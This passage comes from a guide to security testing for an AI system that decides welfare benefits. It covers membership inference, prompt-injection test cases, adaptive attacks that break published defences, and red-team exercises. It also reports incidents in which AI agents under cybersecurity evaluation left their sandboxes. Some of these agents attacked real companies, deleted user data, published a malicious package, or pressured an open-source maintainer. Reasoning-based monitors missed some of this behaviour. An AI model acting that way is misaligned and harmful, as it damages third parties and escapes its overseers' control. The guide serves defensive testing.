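Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, most of the people an attack flags as being in the training data may not have been in it. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. At the rates for the better-protected model, the attack correctly flags about 8 members and wrongly flags 99 other people, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. The result is still a concern if the attacker can investigate further, because membership shows that a person once applied for aid.

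The company needs many records for this test, because with 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single record, and one unusual household could change the result. Jebreel and colleagues also found that the set of flagged records varied greatly between training runs, so deleting the flagged households and retraining is not a reliable fix.

Calculating the ratio of the loss on new records to the loss on training records takes much less computation than running the full attack. In the experiments by Jebreel and colleagues, this ratio was closely related to the attack's success, and on Purchase-100 it fell from 1.70 to 1.22 with the stronger measures. The company could calculate it after every retraining and run the full attack only for releases.

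The Alan Turing Institute's *Membership Inference Attack Testing* points out that no pass mark suits every model. However, differential privacy can supply one for a model that uses it. In its strictest form, differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maximum true-positive rate is about 0.27%. A clearly higher rate would mean that the protection is not working as intended.

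The test is especially important in AESIA's example, where the provider adds noisy data to the original dataset. If the original records stay in the training set and the training method does nothing else to protect them, the noise does not guarantee differential privacy.

### Prompt-injection tests for the report summaries

Suppose again that the company uses a language model to summarise reports from social services. A stored attack could be an invented report about a household with a second home, with an added instruction to leave that home out of the summary. The expected outcome is a summary that mentions the second home, and a short program can check whether it does.

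OWASP recommends pairing each attack with its own check in this way. The report should go through the same upload, filters and prompt as a real one, because a test on the model alone would not cover the protection or the flaws in the surrounding code. The tester should also vary the wording and formatting, since a filter may block only one version of an attack.

Testers can check some protections without the language model. If the summariser could retrieve case files, the tester would request another town's file directly from the service that stores them. The service must refuse such requests regardless of the model's output. OWASP warns that prompt injection can bypass restrictions set only in the prompt.

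*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this advice. It used an automated attacker that learned from failed attempts, and ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups designed to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it. This works well for a known password, but a misleading summary is harder to catch because there may be no fixed text to search for.

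### Tools and their condition

AESIA recommends two free tools for attacking models, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox. ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, and it works with tabular data. OWASP lists Foolbox only for evasion attacks on images and text, so ART is the better choice for the benefits model. OWASP's activity figures for Foolbox date from 2024, so anyone who wants to use it should first check that it is still maintained.

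ART's development has slowed. Cankurt dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the newest version in June 2026. That version also has a published vulnerability. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, an ART component that runs robustness tests in the workflow system Kubeflow calls `torch.load` without `weights_only=True`, so a malicious model file could take over the machine testing it. The company can avoid the component by calling ART's attacks from its own Python code. It should also add ART to the inventory for its development machines and run the tests on a machine without applicants' data.

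For language models, OWASP's *AI Exchange* lists the testing tools PyRIT, Garak, Prompt Fuzzer and Promptfoo. Before relying on any of them, the company should check the tool's latest release and known vulnerabilities. These tools save a lot of work, but they mostly contain published attacks, and OWASP cautions that passing their tests does not protect against new ones.

### How much a clean result proves

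Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a success rate of 1% and 300 attempts, this is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce this result less than 5% of the time. With no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. One success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6%.

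A rate of 1% is not low if an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The assumption of independence often fails too. If the 300 attempts are ten attacks in 30 wordings each, and all wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the company has only ten independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. The company should count distinct kinds of attack as well as attempts.

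Repeating a test helps only if the answer can vary. The benefits classifier gives the same score for the same input on the same machine, so a second run adds nothing and the company needs new inputs. A language model's answers do vary. If an attack works in 5% of runs, the tester has to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. The company might run each stored attack five times after a small prompt change and 60 times before a release. It should record each attack's success rate, because a pass or fail would depend on luck. Even a rise from two successes to five in 300 runs may be only chance.

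### When the grader makes mistakes

Some outcomes, such as whether a summary gives a misleading picture of a household, are hard to check with a simple program. Testers often have another language model grade them, and its errors can distort the results considerably.

Take a grader that recognises 80% of successful attacks and wrongly reports 2% of failed ones as successes. If 100 of 10,000 attacks really succeed, it reports:

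- real successes: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- failed attacks reported as successes: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- reported success rate: 278 ÷ 10,000 = 2.78%

The true rate is 1%, and 71% of the reported successes are false. If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

(2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 1%

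A grader whose only errors are missed successful attacks makes the system look safer than it is. If it recognises 80% of successful attacks and reports none in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1.25%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

These corrections assume that error rates stay the same for new attacks, which is doubtful. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that graders are models that an attack can also fool, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. The company should have a person label a sample of answers, including some that the grader passed, and should grade with simple programs wherever they can check the outcome.

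### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All the bounds above apply only to attacks like those in the suite, but a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to get around it.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated searches that learned from each failure, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, in which a model was trained to resist known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded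 in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had plenty of computing power because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The results are therefore little help in estimating how long an ordinary benefits applicant would need. But they show that a near-zero result on a fixed benchmark can be almost meaningless.

Research from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gaps were smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each defence. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper also proposes its own defence,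 which looks better if the others perform poorly. *PIArena* (2026) found that adaptive attacks beat fixed ones against nearly all defences, and that defences which did well on one benchmark often failed on others.

A useless defence can also look excellent if the attack used to test it rarely works anyway. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence in place. The company should therefore also run each attack with the defence switched off, and exclude attacks that fail without it when measuring how well the defence works.

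A fixed suite also becomes less informative as developers use it. If the company retrains its model on the 300 stored attacks and none then succeeds, the 1% bound no longer holds, because the model has learned from the test cases. Keeping some attacks hidden from the developers delays this problem, but those attacks also become less informative each time the developers adjust the model in response to the results.

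Fixed suites are still worth keeping because they catch regressions with little effort. A new prompt or a retrained model can bring back a flaw that the company fixed months ago, and replaying stored attacks can reveal it. If an old attack works again, the company has found a real problem and usually knows which change to examine first. Nasr and colleagues object to a different use of fixed tests, as proof that a defence is robust.

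The company can run the fixed suite after every change and an adaptive attack before major releases, with its red team supplying new cases. It should set a budget for the adaptive attack and report the result against that budget, for example "no success in 10,000 queries over two days". It should not report a percentage with a confidence bound, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. For the same reason, the 15,000 failed attacks on the output check do not show that its failure rate is below 0.02%, although the formula for independent attempts would give that figure.

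## Red and blue team exercises

An exercise between a red team and a blue team can show whether a clerk would report a strange application, and whether the person who receives an alert at a local authority would know what to do with it. Automated attacks can't show this, because they test the model but not the people who work with it.

In security practice, the blue team defends an organisation against the red team's attack by detecting it, limiting the damage and shutting the attacker out. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the names come from the US military, which used "red teams" to model Soviet behaviour as early as the 1960s, while a blue team represented the US. In a purple team, both sides work together. The attackers carry out one step, the defenders check whether their tools registered it, and they repeat the step until an alert appears.

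### What AESIA's version loses

In AESIA's benefits example, the blue team builds the model and the red team tests each new version. This gives the builders quick feedback and resembles the "break-fix cycles" (repeated rounds of attack and repair) that Microsoft used to make its Phi-3 language models safer.

When a red team finds attacks and the builders fix them, nobody has to detect or stop an attack in progress. Suppose the red team finds that an ineligible household can get aid by trying 40 occupations in a row. The builders retrain the model, and the attack stops working. Nobody has checked whether the fortieth near-identical application would have set off an alarm, who would have received it, or whether that person could have stopped the payment.

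AESIA recommends such alarms, including a history of inputs to detect ones that are extremely close together, with responses that range from logging to blocking, and a dashboard with thresholds to help the deployer spot a possible compromise. An untested alarm may have its threshold set too high or alert someone who no longer works there. AESIA's guide also recommends simulated attacks in periodic audits, but their stated purpose is to uncover undocumented defects, so an auditor could follow the advice without measuring how long the defenders take to respond.

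The builders alone can't act as the defenders, because each local authority runs the benefits system on its own machines. A realistic blue team needs the authority's IT staff, a clerk and whoever answers support calls at the company. In the rest of this section, "blue team" means these defenders.

### Exercises, penetration tests and prompting

People use "red teaming" for at least three activities:

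| Activity | Question for the benefits system | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Which vulnerabilities can testers find and exploit in the upload service in two weeks? | A list of vulnerabilities with evidence and fixes |
| Red team exercise | Can an attacker get money for an ineligible household, and would anyone notice in time? | A timeline of attack steps and the defenders' responses |
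| Prompt-only AI red teaming | Can a misleading report make the language model write a false summary? | A collection of inputs and bad outputs |

A penetration test usually aims to find many flaws in a defined target, so it makes sense to tell the defenders in advance and ask them not to block the testers. In a red and blue team exercise, the attackers need only one path to their objective and may ignore other flaws. A company that replaced its penetration test with an exercise would therefore learn less about how many flaws it has.

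Testing only with prompts covers a smaller part of the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss important vulnerabilities. The benefits classifier takes no prompts, so the equivalent would be to submit forms and look only at the decisions.

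### Planning an exercise

The company should first choose an objective. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards to the ways of causing it, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter. For the benefits system, the objective could be to obtain a grant for an invented household that the rules exclude. This objective has a clear result, unlike "test the security of the AI".

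The threat scenario describes who is attacking and with what resources. Here, the attacker is a small fraud ring with some technical skill, two weeks and no inside help. Feffer and colleagues include among their planning questions whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. If the company gives its red team only two afternoons, a failed attack is weak evidence that the system would withstand a ring with two weeks.

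The company then decides how much to tell the attackers. Telling them nothing is realistic, but they may spend most of their time learning what a real attacker could have found out over months. The company could instead give them the public tender documents and the component inventory on the first day. If they still can't get in by an agreed date, it could give them an ordinary clerk's account so that they can test the later steps too. The report then has to record that help, because taking over the server is a different result when the company supplied the password.

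The rules define the permitted systems, accounts and methods. The town that owns the servers has to give written permission, since the company can't authorise an attack on someone else's machines. The red team uses only invented households, and the payment system discards their grants before it pays out any money. A small control group knows about the exercise and can tell a real intrusion from the simulated one.

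The stop conditions should be specific enough to apply without debate, even in the middle of the night. The attackers stop if they see a real applicant's records, if the service slows down for the public, or if any traffic leaves the agreed network. Either side can call the control group. The attackers must be able to undo each change they make.

During the attack, both teams keep logs using synchronised clocks. For each step, the red team records the time, the method and the result. The blue team records when an alert appeared, when a person read it, what they concluded and what they did. Alert time and reading time need separate columns because late alerts and late reading have different remedies.

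### An attack across the layers

The following results are invented, but each step uses a part of the benefits system that an attacker could plausibly reach:

| Time | Step | Layer | Succeeded? | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | Upload a PDF that exploits a published flaw in an outdated PDF reader | Third-party library | Yes, code runs in the container | No |
| Monday 09:40 | Read the password for file storage from the container's settings | Serving infrastructure | Yes | No |
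| Monday 10:30 | Copy the model file | Model file | Yes | Yes, a person reads the daily report after 22 hours 30 minutes |
| Monday 11:00 | Replace the model file with an altered one | Model file | No, the signature check rejects it | Yes, alert after 2 minutes, read after 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Tuesday | Search the copied model for form entries that win a grant | Learned behaviour | Yes | Impossible, because the search runs on the attackers' machine |
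| Wednesday 10:00 | Submit an application with those entries | Learned behaviour | Yes, the system awards a grant | No |

The signature check's alert arrived quickly, but the official who read it at 14:30 assumed that an update had failed, restored the original file and closed the case. On Tuesday morning, a colleague saw the unusual download in the daily report and changed the storage password, but the attackers had already copied the model.

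Two of the five steps on the town's systems led to a detection, after an average of 13 hours. That average is misleading because it leaves out the three undetected steps. If those steps are counted as taking longer than any measured time, the median result is "not detected". The company should report the result of every step, the time from the first intrusion to the first human response (5 hours 20 minutes here), and whether the defenders stopped the attack before it reached its objective (here they did not).

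In the joint review, the two teams compare their logs. The blue team learns what the "failed update" was, and the red team learns which of its steps left traces that nobody looked at. This is a good time to work as a purple team, with the attackers uploading the PDF again while the defenders watch the logs and write a rule to detect it. Blaming the official who closed the case would be a mistake, because it would give other officials a reason to hide what they see.

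After the exercise, the company updates the PDF reader and moves it into a container without network access or passwords. It gives the service permission to read model files but not to change them. It rewrites the alert to state that someone may have tampered with the model and to name the person to call. It also adds the red team's successful form entries to the regression suite.

An attacker could still copy the model despite these measures, because the service has to read it and every authority has a copy. AESIA advises that exposure of the model should not in itself create a vulnerability, so the company also has to make the sixth step fail for an attacker who has a copy. In the retest, the red team first repeats the original attack path and then looks for a way around the fixes, because reusing only the old PDF would test little more than the update.

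### What red teams have found

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. One was an application that used generative AI to process videos. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team scanned the services the application used and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw (CWE-918), which lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The team uploaded a crafted playlist file and checked the responses for details of internal resources. An attacker might have been able to reach those resources and gain higher privileges.

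The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The attack did not depend on the AI model. Component analysis might have found the old version with less effort, but it would not have shown what an attacker could reach by exploiting it.

In another operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal Python functions. They then hid instructions in content that the model would read, which made it write a script that called those functions and, when run, extracted private user data. The testers wrote all these prompts by hand. Simple methods often worked as well as or better than mathematically optimised ones, so the benefits company should try a reworded PDF before paying for anything more elaborate.

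The paper is good evidence that red teams find flaws that tests of the model alone would miss. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because it describes five cases that the team chose itself and reports no overall success rate. Its standard form for attacks covers the system, the attacker, the methods, the weakness and the impact, but has no field for detection, so even this experienced team's cases don't show whether a defender would have noticed the attack.

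*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. This rate combines all participants and all stages of learning, so it doesn't show how often a beginner would succeed on a first try or an expert on a tenth. It also doesn't show whether a defender would have noticed an attacker who failed about 29 times for every success.

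AI agents can now carry out attacks themselves, and some of the best evidence comes from accidents in 2026, when models under test broke into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models got in by exploiting basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and addresses that required no login. One model scanned about 9,000 targets, then read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

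OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. A small company could use such agents as inexpensive attackers on a test copy of its system. It should also assume that criminals will have similar tools and that missing logins and weak passwords will be among the first weaknesses they try.

### Is AI red teaming ordinary software testing?

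In CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming belongs within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. They give three reasons. First, software has always had safety risks. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Second, ordinary software, such as that in car brakes, also needs testing for reliability in unfamiliar situations. Third, ordinary software can be unpredictable too. Some flaws appear only when operations run in a particular order, and changing a few bytes in a network message can give an attacker full control of a server.

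The practical conclusion is sound. A company that tests AI separately from its other software will do some work twice, and both processes can miss flaws like the one in FFmpeg. The third reason is less convincing. A flaw that depends on timing may be hard to reproduce, but developers can correct the code once they understand it, which they can't do for an adversarial example. Spring and Bawa acknowledge that AI requires some adaptation, and adversarial examples probably require the most.

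They also define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party. Under that definition, neither Microsoft's own red team nor the one in AESIA's example would count.

Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises on generative models and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to report. Some testers with little time kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

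Companies may do more than they publish, as Feffer and colleagues accept. Releasing a system could also be reasonable if the developers fixed the problems first, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had, because the reports gave few details of the fixes and no standard measure of improvement. Feffer and colleagues also found that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism of how organisations use and report red teaming is not a reason to stop doing it.

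The six exercises mostly involved general-purpose chatbots, where failure is hard to define. More than half of the papers dealt with harms with disputed definitions, such as hate speech. The benefits company can define failure more easily because the aid rules determine whether a household qualifies. It can address most of the criticism by recording the tested version, the threat scenario, the attackers' time and access, the results, the areas it did not test and the person responsible for each fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to standardise such reports as an open question.

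The two positions overlap. CISA's established testing would require a defined scope, a criterion for success and a retest, which are largely what Feffer and colleagues found missing. Independence is harder to arrange, because an internal team may hesitate to recommend stopping a release, while an outside team usually lacks the power to stop one. The benefits company could let its outside testers report directly to whoever signs off on the release.

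### When a test reaches real systems

An attacker in a test can do real damage if the test environment has an unintended connection to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses four such cases. In each, a Claude model had to solve a capture-the-flag challenge by breaking into a fictional company's machine and finding a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

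In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its intended target and searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name. In four runs, it attacked that company, and in at least one of them it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security firm's database. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into an unrelated organisation's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

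In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. After trying other routes to the target, it explored further and broke into a third party's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had also concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its run piece by piece, it judged 79% of that evidence to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. A working barrier would have prevented the damage, whichever explanation deserves more weight.

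Follow-up experiments show that a written rule alone achieves little. The researchers replayed parts of the incidents and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule at the top of the prompt would have come long before most of the model's actions.

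The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident, although it had switched on internet access deliberately. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions outside the test's scope, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. In some runs, the prompt had misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable within its intended limits.

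AISI's case also shows why an exercise should measure detection and containment separately. The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July because of unusual traffic through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, which is a good containment time, but the agents had been active for up to three days before the alert.

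### Checks before an attack begins

Most of the necessary checks are simple. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards. For the benefits company, they translate into the following:

- **Close the network and prove it.** Before every run, someone tries to reach a public website, the company's office network and a town's live service from the attacking machine. All three attempts must fail. If the attacker is an AI agent, the only permitted connection goes to the model's provider, and the access key for it stays outside the test environment.
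- **Attack the barrier.** OpenAI's models had no open door but found a way through, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, so a correct configuration may not be enough. Anthropic recommends having the agent look for an escape route under close supervision first, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment.
- **Remove anything real.** The test copy contains no working passwords or applicants' records. Its invented organisations use web addresses reserved for testing, which cannot belong to an actual company.
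- **Write the scope as an instruction.** "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the connection turns out to be open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the agent may then treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.
- **Check that the task has a solution and the stop command works.** A person should solve the task once by the intended route, and then abort a trial run.
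- **Monitor actions as they happen.** The monitor knows the scope, ends the run if the agent leaves it and alerts a person.

The monitor should base its verdict on network traffic and commands as well as the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably detected the behaviour.

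Someone should also search the logs after each run for outside connections. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling records for an outside reviewer.

These precautions conflict with one purpose of the exercise, testing how the town would respond, because a sealed test copy has no clerk on duty and none of the town's own alarms. The company can have AI agents attack the sealed copy while a one-way connection sends the copy's logs to the town's monitoring tools, so the defenders see the alerts they would see in a real attack. Human testers can then carry out the few steps that need the town's live systems, with the control group on the phone.

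## Combining the practices into one development process

A developer may change the benefits service several times a day, while a full red and blue team exercise may happen once a year. The company therefore has to decide which event starts each test, who is responsible for the result and which results stop a release. A release gate is a rule that holds back a version until it achieves the required test results.

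### Five triggers

| Trigger | What runs | Who owns the result | What blocks the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code change | Rule-based SAST, a colleague's review, stored tests for the changed part | The developer who made the change | A new alert with neither a fix nor a written reason, or a failed test |
| Each build | Component analysis of the finished container, signature check on the model file, short DAST run against the list of public endpoints | The lead developer | A reachable flaw that attackers already exploit, an unsigned model file, or a private endpoint that works without a login |
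| Each new model or dataset | Data checks, model-file scan, full regression suite, and a poisoning test if the data or the data checks changed | A tester who did not train the model | More successful attacks than the stored limit allows, or an unexplained shift in the data |
| Each release candidate | Full DAST scan, a language model's search of the code, adaptive attack, membership inference test, and a penetration test before major releases | The tester, while the managing director signs the release | An open critical finding or a missing test record |
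| Fixed intervals | Component analysis daily on every version in use, review of exceptions every quarter, outside penetration test and red and blue team exercise every year | The managing director | Nothing, because the version is already in service, but a serious finding starts an emergency update |

The longer intervals resemble those in AESIA's example of a workplace attendance system. Its provider scans every new release and every new training dataset, reviews security internally every quarter and has an external audit every year. AESIA sets no intervals for the benefits system, but a wrong decision by that system can leave a household without its income, so longer intervals would be hard to justify.

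One change can require several kinds of tests. A PyTorch upgrade changes the code and the build, and it can also shift the model's scores, so the company should test the upgraded model as if it were new. It should do the same after changing the decision threshold. In the announcement of their joint guide, the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the industry association SAFECode advise putting AI-written code through the same tests and reviews as human-written code (CIS and SAFECode, 2026).

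AESIA wants every change to undergo the same types of quality control as the whole system. This is more workable if read to mean that the same standards always apply but the company chooses tests according to what the change could affect, because a literal reading would require red teaming even for a spelling correction. AESIA also distinguishes substantial changes, which may require repeating all or part of the conformity assessment, from non-substantial and predefined ones. The company should classify each change before testing starts, so that pressure to meet a release date doesn't influence the decision.

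Assigning owners is harder in a small company. AESIA recommends separate development and testing teams whatever the provider's size, but its table of suggested owners assigns testing to a "Red/Blue Team Member or QA Team Member". In AESIA's scheme the blue team builds the model, so a blue team member who tested it would be checking their own work. A company of six can't keep a separate testing department, but two developers can test each other's parts, and the person who trained a model doesn't have to sign off its tests.

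Gates also have to be reliable enough that people respect them. Suppose 200 stored tests run on each build, and each one wrongly fails once in 1,000 runs. If these failures are independent, the share of sound builds that the gate blocks is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Developers who see tests fail inconsistently every day will learn to press "run again" without reading the message. Gates on code changes and builds should therefore use tests that give the same result every time. Because a language model's answers vary, its tests fit better at the release stage, with a limit on the success rate. A company that turns on SAST for an existing system should block only new alerts at first and set a deadline for resolving the old ones.

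### Which practice covers which flaw

In the table below, "strong" means that a practice is a sensible first choice for finding that class of flaw. "Partial" means that it finds some cases or needs favourable conditions. The marks are judgements, and they assume that penetration tests include attacks on the model and that model tests include backdoor scanners.

| Flaw class | Component analysis | SAST | Model-file scan | DAST and fuzzing | Model tests | Penetration test | Red and blue teams |
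|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaw in a library | Strong | None | None | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Injection or path traversal in the company's code | None | Strong | None | Strong | None | Strong | Partial |
| Missing login or permission check | None | Partial | None | Strong | None | Strong | Partial |
| Memory error in a C or C++ library | Partial | Partial | None | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
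| Code hidden in a model file | None | None | Strong | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Backdoor in the weights | None | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Adversarial examples | None | None | None | None | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Leak of training data through answers | None | None | None | None | Strong | Partial | None |
| Unsafe settings at a local authority | None | None | None | Partial | None | Strong | Strong |
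| Logic error, such as a duplicate grant | None | None | None | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Attack that nobody notices | None | None | None | None | None | None | Strong |

A method marked "strong" can still miss many vulnerabilities. SAST is marked "strong" for injection, but the best Python scanner in the comparison by Gu and colleagues missed more than half of the real vulnerabilities.

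The rows for backdoors in the weights and for logic errors have no "strong" mark, so the company has to limit the damage from these flaws as well as search for them. It can train the model itself, restrict who may edit the old decisions, and have an official approve unusually large grants. A database shared by the towns could block a second grant to the same household, even if no test finds the faulty code.

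AESIA's list of practices does not include model-file scanning. A company that followed only the list would have at most "partial" protection against code hidden in a model file. A free scanner largely fills this gap.

### One finding from upload to supplier

Suppose that in the yearly exercise, the red team uploads a PDF report containing an attachment whose name includes folder separators. Because the PDF reader saves the attachment under that name, it writes the file outside the upload folder and overwrites one of the service's settings files.

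The tester labels the finding CWE-22, path traversal. The company gave the same label to an earlier flaw, in which the service trusted the name of the uploaded file. The developers fixed how the service handled that name but didn't consider names inside the file, so the repeated label suggests that the first fix was too narrow.

The service needs only the text of the report, so the developers switch off attachment saving altogether. This is safer than checking each attachment's name, because the code that saves them no longer runs.

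Next, the developers work out why SAST missed the flaw. The scanner was set up to treat uploads as untrusted, but it had no description of the PDF reader's function for saving attachments, so it didn't flag the call. They write a rule that flags every call to this function and to others that unpack files under names taken from an archive or document.

They run the rule on all of the company's code and find the same call in a tool that imports old case reports for training. An attacker could use this ordinary path traversal to overwrite training data with a crafted report and so poison the model. The red team would probably not have found this, because the import tool runs only on the company's own machines.

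A harmless copy of the PDF goes into the automated tests. On each build, a script uploads it and checks that no file appears outside the upload folder and that the report's text still arrives. Without the second check, a service that rejected every PDF would pass.

The PDF reader is also at fault, because it should never write outside the folder the caller chose. The company reports this privately to the reader's maintainers, with the affected version, the harmless sample, a suggested fix and a proposed publication date. Meanwhile, the company sends its own update to every local authority. If the company learns that someone is already exploiting the flaw, the reporting deadlines of the Cyber Resilience Act may apply.

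The last step is to correct whatever let the flaw through. Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026) reports that the first edition of the guide by CIS and SAFECode recommends using root-cause analysis to improve tools, training and threat models, and giving feedback to the makers of external tools. Here, the threat model listed the name of an uploaded file as hostile input but not the names inside the file.

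If the red team had found an adversarial example instead, there would be no faulty line of code to write a rule for. The closest equivalent to searching the code is to try the same kind of change on other occupations, other towns' settings and earlier models still in use.

### A complete test record

AESIA lists the minimum contents of a test record. For the PDF finding, the failed test and the later retest could look like this:

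| Field | Failed test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Test and run | upload-031, run 118 | upload-031, run 131 |
| Data version | decisions-11 | decisions-11 |
| Model version | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Expected result | No file outside the upload folder, report text stored | The same |
| Result obtained | One file in the settings folder, report text stored | No file outside the upload folder, report text stored |
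| Verdict | Not validated | Validated |
| Criticality | High | Not required after a pass |
| Earlier failed test | None | Run 118 |
| Fix applied | None yet | Saving of attachments switched off |
| *Added:* code and container version | 7.3.0 | 7.3.1 |
| *Added:* tester and date | Red team, 8 March | Second developer, 11 March |

AESIA's minimum does not include the last two rows, but the example shows why a company needs them. The data and the model are identical in both runs, so without the code version, nobody could tell which copy of the software passed. For tests of the model, the record should also include the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the permitted changes, because "no successful attack" could refer to ten attempts or ten thousand.

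Tools can fill in most of these fields automatically, but a person has to set the criticality, preferably someone whose release doesn't depend on it.

### Exceptions with an end date

Developers sometimes have to mitigate a finding before a complete fix is ready, or release a system before every finding is resolved. The second PyTorch flaw, CVE-2026-24747, is a reasonable candidate for an exception because the upgrade can wait until the next planned release.

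The written exception should state the flaw, the affected versions, the reason for waiting, the temporary protection, and the person responsible. It also needs an end date, say 30 days away, and a condition that ends it sooner, such as a report that attackers are exploiting the flaw. When the date passes, the gate should block the next build automatically, because an exception that someone has to remember to close tends to become permanent.

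The longer exceptions last, the more are open at once. A company that grants four a month for 90 days each will have about 12 open at any time. Cutting the period to 30 days reduces this to about four, if the developers fix the flaws rather than renew the exceptions. The quarterly review should therefore count renewals separately.

Local authorities may also need to know about security weaknesses that remain unresolved. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, requires developers to tell the organisations that run a system about AI security threats the developers cannot resolve. If a town knows that its system is vulnerable to certain form entries, it can at least have a clerk check those applications by hand.

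### Test duties in supplier contracts

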